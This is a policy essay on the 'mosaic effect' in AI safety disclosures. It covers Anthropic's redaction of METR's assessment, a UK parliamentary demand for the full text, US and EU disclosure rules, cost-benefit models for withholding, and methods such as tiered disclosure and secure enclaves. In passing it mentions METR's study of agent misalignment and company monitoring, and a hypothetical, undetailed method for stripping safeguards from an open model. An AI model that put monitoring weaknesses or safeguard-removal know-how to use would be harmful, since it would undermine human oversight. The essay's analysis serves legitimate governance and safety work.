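Her calculation is nevertheless an example of the mosaic effect in a heavily redacted report. She used a headline figure and a textbook economic model to estimate how much faster the researchers were working, which METR's published conclusion did not contain. The redactions apparently did protect what a rival would want most, since her calculation gives no hint of which methods the researchers found.

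### The exchange with Parliament

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. He gave the company until 4 December to provide it or explain each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. In a letter to Byrne, White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, wrote that all the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She also accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

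Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but pointed out that Anthropic could still give the committee a copy in confidence, and asked it to do so by 11 December. He also wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety".

White's reason explains why Anthropic would not publish the evidence, but not why it would refuse to let the committee read it. She may have assumed that the MPs would publish whatever they received, as Commons committees usually do with written evidence. Anthropic could also argue that each extra reader makes a leak more likely, and that a committee's members and staff are not used to guarding secrets that a rival company or a foreign government would pay for. That concern about the committee's security would be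 reasonable, but White did not raise it.

She did not explain the redactions individually either. The letter treats everything Anthropic removed as one class, whether it was a forecast for a future model or a number that only a well-informed rival could use. If a US agency had answered a FOIA request this way, a court could have asked it for an itemised index, but Anthropic is a private company and had no such duty. Itemising the redactions in public would also have raised METR's difficulty with labels, though a confidential reply would have avoided most of that.

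Commons committees can formally demand papers, but Parliament has little practical means of punishing a refusal. In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress use its stronger powers to subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supported the proposal. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the assessment at all.

Legislators who got the full text would probably need help understanding it. METR's specialists had eleven weeks and could question the people who produced the data, and they still disagreed somewhat among themselves. But an MP with a confidential copy could at least ask another specialist whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

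### Fewer redactions, but not always more evidence

Earlier in the year, METR ran a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of misalignment risks from the AI agents they use internally, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

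The difference is most likely due to the subject matter. To judge whether an AI agent might act against its developer, people need to see how the agent behaves and how well the developer supervises it. A rival learns relatively little from this about how to train a better model. But a rival would also want the data on training, methods and compute that people need to understand why a company's research is accelerating.

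If so, these companies worry more about competitors than about attackers. Descriptions of how agents misbehave and how companies monitor them are fragments that could in principle help an attacker find a weak safeguard, yet the companies let METR publish what it considered important. But METR may have left out the most hazardous details without being asked, which would have left the companies less to remove.

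The number of redactions can also be misleading. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which deals with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, mentions no specific redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on. But the risk report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic only summarised, including internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used a model. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying evidence.

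Readers can see from a black bar that something is missing, and may ask why. If an author summarises a survey in one sentence and leaves out the answers, there is nothing to redact and no obvious occasion to give a reason. A company that wanted to avoid criticism for its redactions could simply write less.

### Names and dates

Developers show the clearest signs of mosaic reasoning in smaller omissions. In its October 2026 incident report, Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and details of each case. Some of those details were probably sensitive mainly because they could reveal a name, so withholding them implies the mosaic argument.

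Anthropic and OpenAI left exact dates out of their joint statement on cryptography. The dates alone wouldn't help anyone break a cipher, but they might help someone work out which model made the discovery, or how long one company took to repeat the other's result. The companies may also have had a more ordinary reason for leaving them out, such as avoiding a dispute over who was first.

### What the rules allow

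Four sets of rules govern what developers may leave out of their public safety documents. They apply to the companies' own frameworks and reports, so none clearly determines what Anthropic may remove from an assessment that METR wrote under a voluntary agreement.

| Rules | Permitted grounds for leaving something out | Must the developer give reasons? | Who may see more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Yes, as far as the grounds for redaction allow | No routine access to the full text, but the developer must keep it for five years |
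| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Public safety, trade secrets, privacy, information that other laws protect | No | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division, on request |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information | No | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Increased risk, or commercial sensitivity out of proportion to the benefit to society | No | Trusted actors, including home governments, "as appropriate" |

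California has the strictest requirement to give reasons for redactions. A large developer that redacts its safety framework must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, but only to the extent that the concerns behind the redaction permit. This exception covers the problem METR described, in which an accurate label would reveal part of the secret. A developer that simply prefers a vague label could also use the exception, and readers would find it hard to tell the difference.

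California does not give officials a general right to read what a developer has redacted, although the attorney general could presumably seek it when enforcing the law. Large developers must separately send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

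New York's legislature took nearly the opposite approach. The bill it passed did not require developers to justify redactions to the public, but it let state officials request the safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so these provisions may have changed.

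The EU code, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, gives a regulator the most complete text. Signatories send the AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports, redacted only where national security laws require it. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove commercially sensitive information without marking or explaining the gaps. Readers in Europe may therefore know less than readers in California about what is missing.

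The Seoul commitments, which governments and companies agreed to at an AI summit in May 2024, have no legal force. Of the four, they are the only ones that call for a developer to weigh the commercial cost of disclosure against its benefit to society. Anthropic used a similar test in its 2025 pilot report. White's letter also refers to a trade-off, but she did not explain how the company weighed the two sides for any particular piece of evidence.

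None of these rules mentions information that becomes sensitive only in combination. The US order on classified information does, and it requires an official to identify a new association that the separate items do not reveal. The AI rules have no equivalent test, but their wording is broad enough to allow the same reasoning. A developer could remove a chip count as a trade secret on the grounds that a rival could combine it with a training date and a test score. It could also give "trade secret" as its justification for removing a full description of the training method.

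Trade secret law makes this ambiguity worse. In the United States, a combination of individually public facts can be a trade secret if it gives its owner an advantage. As with a classified compilation, the protection applies to the combination, and each public fact stays public. A developer that withholds one fact because it might complete a combination is also making a claim about what its rivals already have. An official could not check that claim from the unredacted document alone, and none of the four sets of rules requires the developer to supply the rest of the information needed to check it.

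## Does the mosaic effect justify blanket withholding?

The mosaic effect sometimes justifies withholding a particular fragment, but it rarely justifies withholding a whole class of AI safety information. The argument for withholding requires several claims to be true at once, which is easy to believe about the last missing detail of a dangerous method but much harder about most of what a safety report contains.

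### The argument for secrecy

No frontier developer appears to have published this argument in full. At its strongest, it has six premises:

1. Fragments that are harmless individually can reveal something sensitive in combination.
2. Someone who is able and willing to combine them has the other fragments, or will get them.
3. The conclusion they would reach would do serious harm.
4. Withholding this fragment would stop them from reaching it, or at least delay them.
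5. The harm avoided is greater than the fragment's value to the public.
6. Nothing narrower would protect the secret, such as removing one figure or showing the document to a few trusted people.

If all six are true of an item, the developer should withhold it. If they are true of nearly every item in a class, the developer can reasonably withhold the whole class without examining each item.

Even critics such as Jaffer accept the first premise, but it establishes only that fragments can combine. Many never do, because they are redundant or unrelated.

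### Who has the other fragments?

A developer seldom knows what information others already have. Former staff remember what they worked on, rivals do research they don't publish, and AI agents have made it easy to match clues. A cautious developer might assume the worst case, that somebody lacks only the fragment in question.

However, an assembler who knows more than the developer thinks may already have reached the conclusion, in which case the fragment adds nothing. Suppose a developer considers three possibilities about a rival equally likely. If the rival knows very little, the fragment would raise its chance of working out the secret by 1 percentage point. If it has every other piece, the increase would be 60 points, and if it already knows the secret, zero. The average is about 20 points, a third of the worst case. This may still be enough to justify withholding the fragment, but not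 knowing what the rival knows is no reason to use the 60-point figure.

AI makes it more likely that someone will combine fragments that are already public. It may also make it less effective to withhold one more fragment, since the strongest system in Rollings and Oard's experiment could often infer a secret in another way.

### Harm to a company's lead

If a rival copies a company's training method, the company loses money, but the public may benefit from better or cheaper products. A developer that wants to count its own loss as a public harm needs a further argument, and the best one is that if rivals catch up, the leading company may feel it has less time to test each model. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, agree that competition encourages AI companies to advance at the expense of thorough safety work, although they want companies to disclose more.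 Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment because the details could accelerate other developers, a reason that may reflect this concern as well as a commercial one.

The race argument is fairly convincing for methods, because a rival that learns a better method can use it to go faster. It is weaker for evidence of how fast a company is advancing. Such evidence may make a rival try harder, but governments also need it if they want to slow the race. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80% of its merged code*, Anthropic said it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same. Nobody can verify a slowdown without evidence of each company's speed. Inspectors could examine that evidence in confidence, so the public may not need all of it. But withholding it from everyone would make an agreement to slow down harder to reach.

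Anthropic has itself published some evidence of this kind. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were each producing about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company also disclosed results from an internal test of how much models can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These figures show rivals that AI can greatly speed up some research tasks, but not how to achieve this. The evidence Anthropic later redacted may have been more revealing. Even so, the company evidently considers some information about the speed of its research safe enough to publish.

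### Would secrecy work?

Secrecy protects some things much better than others. Swire (2004) explains in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* that hiding a defence works best against a first attack, and much less well when attackers can probe it easily and learn from each attempt. Anyone with an account can probe a public chatbot's safeguards, but outsiders cannot probe an unpublished training method this way, so secrecy protects the method for longer.

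If withholding information only delays a discovery, the developer should count only the harm that the delay prevents. A six-month delay may prevent a great deal of harm if people use the time to repair a vulnerable system, but very little if nobody does anything.

### What the public loses

It is easier to imagine an attacker using a fact than a stranger using it to fix something. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, tried to account for both uses by modelling a government and a terrorist group that each search for weak points, one to defend them and the other to attack them. In the model, publishing general information speeds up both searches. They found that this could still reduce the expected damage if the defenders, including outside researchers, were better at using the information, but that any release would be harmful if the terrorists were much better at using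 it.

One of their examples is the fingerprint system that the United States introduced to keep out known terrorists. The researchers Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja used published data on the performance of fingerprint readers to show that a terrorist could exploit the system by making his prints less clear. They also found a remedy, scanning more fingers when the prints were poor, and the programme began adopting a version of it. Its managers had never considered this kind of evasion, so they would not have known to ask an expert about it.

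This example applies more to safety evidence than to training methods. An outside researcher might notice that a test of dangerous abilities is too easy, or that a monitoring system misses an obvious trick, and the developer could then fix the problem. Details of a more efficient training method would do little to help anyone make a model safer.

Publishing a weakness can also pressure a company to pay for the repair. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised the list of threats that guards at power plants must be able to defeat. It left out some weapons that intelligence analysts considered a real threat, because the industry said defending against them would cost too much. Shapiro and Siegel argue that public exposure can lead companies to spend more on protection. An AI company has a similar conflict of interest, since it pays for its safeguards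 while much of the benefit goes to other people.

Insiders may also stop looking for evidence they would rather not find. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found the way Japan's nuclear industry was run before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. They worry that AI companies could repeat this pattern with models they use only internally.

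Outsiders especially need evidence about unreleased models because they can't test them. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that developers should provide assurances about these models, without necessarily sharing everything. Such evidence can change informed people's minds. According to Mowshowitz, adding recent internal models raised one estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times, and METR's findings surprised many people, including METR. But rivals can't test unreleased models either, so the evidence most valuable to the public may also be the most valuable to rivals.

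### Is there really nothing narrower?

The sixth premise is probably the weakest, because developers have already used narrower measures successfully. Anthropic, for example, redacted some passages of its pilot risk report without withholding the rest. METR (2025) reviewed the report and found that Anthropic's published reasons justified the redactions on balance. It also thought the report's evidence was reasonably complete.

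Developers can also share information without publishing it. METR uses six levels of confidentiality, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name.

Sharing information selectively has drawbacks too. Shapiro and Siegel point out that every new reader adds some risk, and that officials can choose the right experts only if they understand the problem well enough to know whom to ask. A few reviewers might therefore miss a flaw that someone outside the group would have noticed. This is a reason to prefer publication where it is safe, but it doesn't support withholding the information from everyone.

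### A rule for one item

The premises suggest a simple rule. A developer should withhold a fragment if

Δp × H > V

where Δp is the fragment's marginal contribution, H is the harm that would follow if the assembler reached the conclusion, and V is the fragment's value to the public. The two sides need a common unit, and money is convenient for invented examples.

Suppose a company discovers a five-step method for removing the safeguards from a downloadable model. Other researchers have already published four of the steps. The fifth is a single setting, which would mean nothing to a reader who didn't know the other four. A criminal group has a 10 per cent chance of finding the setting itself, and a 70 per cent chance of making the method work if the company publishes the setting. Success would cause $500 million of damage, and nobody could recall the copies already downloaded. Publishing the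 setting would help safety researchers, a benefit worth $5 million.

The marginal contribution is 0.6, so publishing would cause an expected $300 million of harm for a benefit of $5 million. The company should withhold the setting. This would be true even if it had overestimated the damage by a factor of fifty, since the expected harm would still be 0.6 × $10 million, or $6 million.

Now suppose that another company has promised to add stronger safeguards to any model that solves at least half of a set of hacking tasks. It has released a new model and must decide whether to publish a pass-or-fail result. Criminals can already buy access to the model, so publishing would raise their chance of causing $500 million of damage by only 0.1 percentage points, an expected harm of $0.5 million. If customers and regulators know that the model reached the threshold, they can check whether the company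 has kept its promise. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that they would find a missing safeguard and prevent $100 million of damage. The expected benefit is then $10 million, so the company should publish the result.

The possible damage is $500 million in both examples. The decisions differ because the setting is the only piece the criminals still need, while they would learn little from the test result that they could not find out themselves.

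A pass-or-fail result is less useful when a model is close to the threshold. Anthropic gave such a result when it stated that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

### A release cannot be undone

The rule can lead to a bad decision if a developer considers only what is public today. Suppose other researchers had published only two of the other four steps in the first example. Publishing the setting might then raise the criminals' chance of success from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent, adding $2.5 million in expected harm. This is less than the $5 million benefit, so the rule appears to favour publishing.

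But suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will publish the missing steps next year. If that happens, the setting would add 60 points to the criminals' chance instead of half a point. Averaging over both possibilities gives an increase of about 18 points and an expected harm of about $92 million. The company should wait, because it can publish the setting later but cannot withdraw it once it is published. In this example, even a 1 per cent chance that the other steps will appear is enough to justify withholding the setting.

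This is a strong argument for secrecy about methods that could cause great harm. It is weaker for test results, which usually become less useful to an attacker once a newer model replaces the one tested. Waiting can also harm people who need the information now. If the model in the second example lacks a promised safeguard, customers who learn this a year later will have used it unprotected for a year.

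### From one item to a whole class

A hypothetical company has 100 items of safety information. Four are like the missing setting, so publishing each would do $295 million more harm than good. The other 96 are like the pass or fail result, and publishing each would do $9.5 million more good than harm.

| Policy | Net benefit compared with publishing nothing |
|---|---|
| Publish everything | −$268 million |
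| Publish nothing | $0 |
| Publish the 96 safe items | $912 million |
| Publish the safe items and three dangerous ones by mistake | $27 million |

Examining the items individually is better than publishing all or none of them, even if the reviewer misses three of the four dangerous ones. A defender of blanket withholding would still be right that publishing nothing is better than publishing everything.

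If the company worries that the four gaps would show readers where to look, it could also withhold twenty safe items as cover. That would cost $190 million, but the company would still gain $722 million by publishing the remaining 76.

If 90 of the 100 items were dangerous, however, the company would gain only $95 million by publishing the ten safe ones, and a single mistake would cost $295 million. Blanket withholding would be sensible unless the reviewer was almost perfect. The policy is therefore justified when the inequality holds for nearly every item, or when reviewers are so bad at telling dangerous items from safe ones that review achieves very little.

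These totals assume that each item contributes separately. Because of the mosaic effect, publishing one item may make another more dangerous, so a reviewer has to reconsider the remaining items after each release. This slows the review but doesn't make it impossible.

Nobody appears to have counted how many items of AI safety information satisfy the inequality. The best precedent is a RAND study of federal mapping data. After the September 2001 attacks, US agencies restricted public access to some information about the location and layout of important sites, and two of them asked RAND whether attackers could use it. In *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004) examined 629 federal datasets that seemed especially likely to describe such sites. Fewer than 6 per cent looked potentially useful to an attacker, fewer than 1 per cent were both useful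 and hard to replace from other sources, and none was essential for an attack. RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004) reports that four databases were both useful and unique, and that agencies had already stopped publishing all four.

Baker and colleagues recommended asking whether information would be useful to attackers, whether they could get it elsewhere, and whether the security benefit of restricting it outweighed the cost to society. The first two questions help estimate how much disclosure would add to what attackers can already learn. Shapiro and Siegel praised the study but complained that it gave officials no comparably clear questions for judging the information's value to society.

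An AI company's internal training data probably contains a higher proportion of sensitive items than government maps do. The RAND team may also have missed datasets that would be useful only in combination. Still, the study shows that a class of information can sound dangerous yet contain only a few items worth withholding.

### Who chooses the numbers?

Without some estimate of how much a disclosure adds to what is already known, the mosaic theory has no obvious limit. A company could refuse to name its caterer because lunch orders might reveal the size of a secret project. The journalism scholar Charles Davis told Defense Media Network that the theory is so ambiguous that governments can use it to justify withholding whatever they consider dangerous. Pozen objected that agencies' claims were unfalsifiable.

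The rule provides a stopping point only if its user estimates honestly. In the second example, a company that didn't want to admit crossing its threshold could claim that the result would raise the criminals' chance by 3 percentage points instead of 0.1. The expected harm would then be $15 million, more than the result's public value of $10 million, and the rule would favour secrecy. An outsider who can't see the evidence has no good way to tell which estimate is right.

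Government agencies can also choose convenient numbers, but FOIA makes disclosure the default, and a requester can challenge a refusal in court. When Ryan Shapiro sued for information about the FBI's use of the mosaic theory in FOIA cases, the D.C. Circuit reversed a ruling for the bureau because the bureau had not explained itself well enough. British public authorities have a comparable duty under several exemptions. ICO's *The prejudice test* (2013), guidance from the UK's information regulator, requires them to identify the interest at stake and the nature of the harm, and to show that disclosure would be likely to cause it.

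By contrast, a private AI company has no general duty to disclose what it knows, only specific duties under laws such as California's. A reader who thinks a redaction is unjustified usually can't ask a judge to examine the passage.

The company's reasons are also more mixed. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) separates an organisation's security motive (whether disclosure would make people safer) from its competitive motive (whether disclosure would help it win in the market). Both can apply to the same redaction, and readers may be unable to tell which one decided it. The competitive motive can also favour openness. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic had filed to go public days before it published its figures on faster research, so investors had reason to be interested in them. But the competitive motive gives a company little reason to publish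 evidence that makes its products look unsafe.

Officials also have selfish motives for secrecy. Shapiro and Siegel note that an official who releases information about a place that terrorists later attack may be blamed, even if the release was right on balance. In their survey of 186 people working in homeland security, 67 per cent said that the use of labels restricting unclassified information had increased since 2000, and only five people said it had decreased.

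Courts defer to intelligence agencies partly because the agencies know things about adversaries that judges don't. An AI company has a weaker claim to deference. It understands its own technology better than any outsider and may learn a good deal about rivals by hiring their staff, but it has no intelligence service to find out what criminals or foreign governments know.

In one respect, a company has a better claim to secrecy than a government agency. The company paid for its research, and the public has no obvious right to a method that makes its products cheaper to build, whereas an agency's records concern the public's business. But having paid for the research does little to justify hiding evidence that a model could endanger people outside the company, who bear much of the risk without having agreed to it.

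A company that hides such evidence may eventually have to defend that decision in court. Kierans and colleagues note that US judges decide whether someone was negligent by asking what was reasonable, not just what was common. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, even though other tugboats commonly lacked one. An AI company might also be unable to excuse its secrecy by showing that its rivals were just as secretive. But such a case usually reaches a judge only after someone has been harmed, and the secrecy can make it hard for them to prove what the company knew.

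## How can safety evidence be released without completing the picture?

A developer can often release useful safety evidence without letting others piece together sensitive information by changing how exact the evidence is, when it appears and who receives it. Each measure prevents only some ways of combining facts, so a developer usually needs several.

### Checking each release against earlier ones

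In a cumulative review, a developer checks a new document against a record of what is already public. The reviewers have to start from the secrets they want to protect, because there are too many combinations of public facts to examine. If a company has published 200 facts, they form 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million sets of three, but the company may have only a dozen secrets. For each secret, the reviewers list the public facts that bear on it, including facts from suppliers, the press and former staff. They then ask testers who don't know the secret to work it out, giving some the record alone and others the record and the new document. The difference between the two groups' success rates is an estimate of how much the document adds to the risk of disclosure.

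Checking a new release against a record of earlier ones is probably the best protection against subtraction and against facts that reveal something only when combined, since both often depend on an earlier release. A reviewer with the record would notice, for instance, that readers could use last year's average to work out a score the company now wants to redact.

The reviewers can still miss facts that only a rival knows or that someone publishes later. The record is also dangerous because it lists the company's secrets next to the clues to them, so anyone who stole it would have little left to piece together. No frontier developer appears to have published a procedure for this kind of review.

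### Less exact figures, or later ones

Publishing a range instead of an exact figure makes calculations based on it less precise. In the first invented example, a rival inferred a fourfold improvement in training from a count of 50,000 chips, a training period and a nine-point gain on a test. If the company had said only that it had between 25,000 and 100,000 chips, the rival would have estimated that the new model took between one and four times as much compute as the old one. The extra compute would explain zero to six of the nine points, and the remaining three to nine points would imply a training improvement equivalent to a twofold to eightfold increase in compute. The rival could still tell that training had improved, but not by exactly how much. To hide the improvement itself, the company would have needed to extend the range to 200,000 chips.

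Readers can also combine ranges to get a narrower one. If a company reports 40,000 to 80,000 chips in March and 20,000 to 50,000 in June, and hasn't bought or sold any in between, readers can work out that it has between 40,000 and 50,000. A company can prevent this by using the same set of bands in every report.

When a company reports a figure only against a threshold, readers learn just whether the figure is above or below that limit. This can mislead them when the figure is close to the limit, as in the Anthropic statement that Brinsa criticised. Anthropic could have added that the figure was within 10 per cent of the limit.

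Delaying publication works for facts that will stop being useful to attackers while they are still useful to the public, such as a weakness in a filter that the company is about to repair. It doesn't work for facts that are mainly useful as a warning. Belfield (2025) argues in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* that if companies announced in advance when they expected to finish training a model, evaluators could plan their tests, and schools and job centres could prepare. Publishing the dates a year later would protect the company's release plans but lose most of this benefit.

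A developer could also add a random error to a figure before publishing it. This works well for counts of many people, as in census data. If a company's filters blocked 4,000 users last month, an error of about 10 in either direction would hide whether they blocked any particular person. But an error large enough to hide a single test score would make the score useless.

If the company published the same figure repeatedly with a new error each time, readers could average the errors away, so it should choose one error and keep it. When the figures change, the privacy losses still accumulate, by the composition theorem. The company should also tell readers how large the errors usually are, or readers who notice that the totals don't add up may think it falsified them. No frontier developer appears to protect its safety findings this way.

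### Redactions that someone has to defend

Redaction removes a fragment completely, but a company may remove too much. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes that a committee sign a form for every restriction, covering:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do
- whether a narrower measure, such as removing part of the material, would be enough
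- how widely the material may circulate
- when, or under what condition, the committee will reconsider

The committee would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an outside expert. A company could replace the expert with its own safety team where the knowledge is proprietary, but it would still have to name an external reviewer for any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk. A public log would record the categories of material withheld, the review date and the members' names. Anyone could challenge a restriction, and a second committee with at least half new members would consider the case.

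Naming the members might counter their fear of blame for a harmful release, because critics could then also blame them for a needless redaction.

To address the mosaic effect, the form also needs a question about which other fragments someone would need to complete the picture and who is likely to have them. Rivals could also use the redaction log to work out where to look, a problem METR had when describing Anthropic's redactions. Broader categories in the log would reveal less, but they would also make a bad redaction harder to challenge.

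California already requires large developers to give reasons for redactions in their safety frameworks, while Navaie's committee is still a proposal. Navaie has tested a related scoring system on eight published papers, but that test doesn't show how well a committee would handle a real dispute with a company.

### Who should receive what?

Tiered disclosure gives each audience a different amount of detail. Navaie compares this approach to that of drug companies, which publish their trial protocols and side-effect data but not how they make the drug. An AI developer could similarly publish how it tested a model but not how it trained the model.

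*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) set out an early version of tiered disclosure. Governments would receive the most information, including details of current and planned training runs. Independent experts and other developers would receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards, though developers would have to share such information themselves to receive it. An incident report, for example, would describe what went wrong but leave out the model's design, data and compute. The proposal dates from when a US executive order required developers to report to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

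Kolt and colleagues recognised that these categories overlap, because a technique that makes a model safer can also make it more capable. They also suggested removing developers' names from some reports, but warned that readers might still identify a developer from the evaluations it had run. This is a mosaic problem too, and it is worse when only a few companies could have written the report.

Belfield considered what companies should share before they begin training. Belfield thought they could probably publish the names of their outside evaluators and how long the evaluators will have, because companies usually publish the names later anyway. The public would learn only whether a company's security precautions met its commitments, while its home government would learn what the precautions were. Belfield did not set a fixed audience for information about training dates, compute and data,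 because each would help the public prepare but could also reveal a company's costs and plans to rivals.

Governments could use the mosaic effect to check what companies report. Belfield suggests comparing a run's length, compute, data and expected abilities, which should roughly fit together. Suppose a company told its government that it would use 50,000 chips for 100 days but reported only 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At the chip speed from the first example, the total should be about 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup>, more than three times the reported figure. An official could then ask whether the chips were idle for much of the time or the company had left something out.

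According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the forum's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed in March 2025 to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and to use it only for listed safety and security purposes. The forum says this has led to concrete improvements but doesn't describe them. The limit on use is hard to enforce, because an engineer who learns something about a rival's model can't forget it when working on a different project.

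*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, recommends a single report on the risks of models that companies use internally, which would satisfy the Californian, New York and EU rules. Companies would mostly keep signs that an employee might be a threat out of the public summary and share them confidentially with regulators.

Tiered disclosure prevents combinations that need facts from more than one audience, but only while each audience keeps its part secret. It can also keep the right people from seeing the full picture. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending some information only to specialist agencies. If a biosecurity agency learned that a model could design a dangerous experiment, and a cybersecurity agency learned that it could break into automated laboratories, neither might notice that the same model could do both. Developers must also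 be willing to share information through the tiers. Anthropic, for example, refused a UK parliamentary committee's first request for METR's full assessment.

### An evaluator who sees the evidence

If an outside evaluator publishes only its conclusion that a risk is low, someone piecing disclosures together has no figures to subtract or average. How far readers can trust the conclusion depends partly on how much control the evaluator's terms give the company over the text. METR has worked under at least three sets of terms in 2026.

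*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR's reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But under such terms, readers may never learn about a review that a company vetoed. In METR's spring study of four developers, each company received a private report and decided which of its non-public evidence METR could publish, though METR says the companies had no editorial control.

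The newest terms give METR more access and Anthropic less control. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that by October, six METR staff had company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain kinds of information but can't veto a report. METR also keeps its right to disclose important redactions under the approach to risk assessment it published in October. It takes no donations from AI companies or their staff, but critics worry about conflicts of interest and point to the record of financial auditing.

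Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, although she works at METR. Companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Evaluators therefore have to use judgement, and if the evidence stays private, other researchers can't learn from it or develop better standards. This objection is strong when an evaluator estimates something new, such as how much AI is speeding up research, but matters less when the evaluator only has to confirm that a company ran the tests it promised.

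Companies and evaluators are also still working out what evaluators inside a company should see and how they should report it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for either.

### A new place to assemble a mosaic

An evaluator that works with several developers can combine their secrets. If it knows that one company's progress has stalled and that another solved the same problem by changing its data, a careless remark by its staff could point the first company to the solution. METR faces this risk because it saw non-public material from four developers for its spring study.

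METR tries to keep pieces of confidential information separate, even among its own staff. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can see the model's outputs, and they keep a separate, private copy of the analysis code. Staff also watch for small details that could reveal a client, such as meeting names on a screen outside a room or a bet on a public prediction market.

Even a truthful denial can be a problem, because it "reveals information by exclusion". If a METR employee denies having access to three companies' new models but declines to comment on a fourth's, the listener can guess that METR is testing the fourth. METR also discourages its staff from making sweeping claims, such as that no laboratory can yet do a certain task, because such a claim would summarise everything they had seen in confidence.

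These precautions don't protect METR from every attack. METR (2026) disclosed in *Update on Security at METR* that in March attackers stole a key for using public AI models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

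Using several evaluators would make it harder to steal every company's secrets at once. Suppose any evaluator has a 2 per cent chance of a serious breach each year. If one evaluator holds four companies' secrets, there is a 2 per cent chance that all of them are stolen. If each company has its own evaluator and breaches are independent, the chance of at least one breach rises to about 8 per cent, but the chance that all four companies' secrets are stolen in the same year falls to less than one in a million. The disadvantage is that no single evaluator could compare the companies. A small team could compare them using only the evaluators' conclusions, but it would have to take those on trust, as the public does.

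### Checking a claim without seeing the data

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, explain that an evaluator may also want to hide information, such as test questions that a developer could train a model on or that contain dangerous information. There is a mutual privacy problem when the evaluator and the model's owner each need information that the other wants to hide. Bucknall and colleagues argue that existing evaluation methods handle this problem poorly, especially on the evaluator's side, and they consider hardware and cryptography as possible solutions.

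A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look inside. An evaluation could work like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that runs the test and releases only the score.
2. The hardware produces a signed fingerprint of the program, so that both sides can check it is the right one.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted model and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
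4. The program decrypts both inside the enclave, runs the test and releases the score.

OpenMined, a nonprofit, has tried evaluating a model inside a secure enclave with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using a small, old model and harmless questions. The trial showed that the basic procedure works, but it did not show that the enclave is secure enough for a frontier model that a foreign government wants to steal. A flaw in the hardware could expose both sides' secrets. Even a perfect enclave releases a score, which can be combined with other information, and an evaluator who could run unlimited tests might gradually learn much of what the enclave was hiding.

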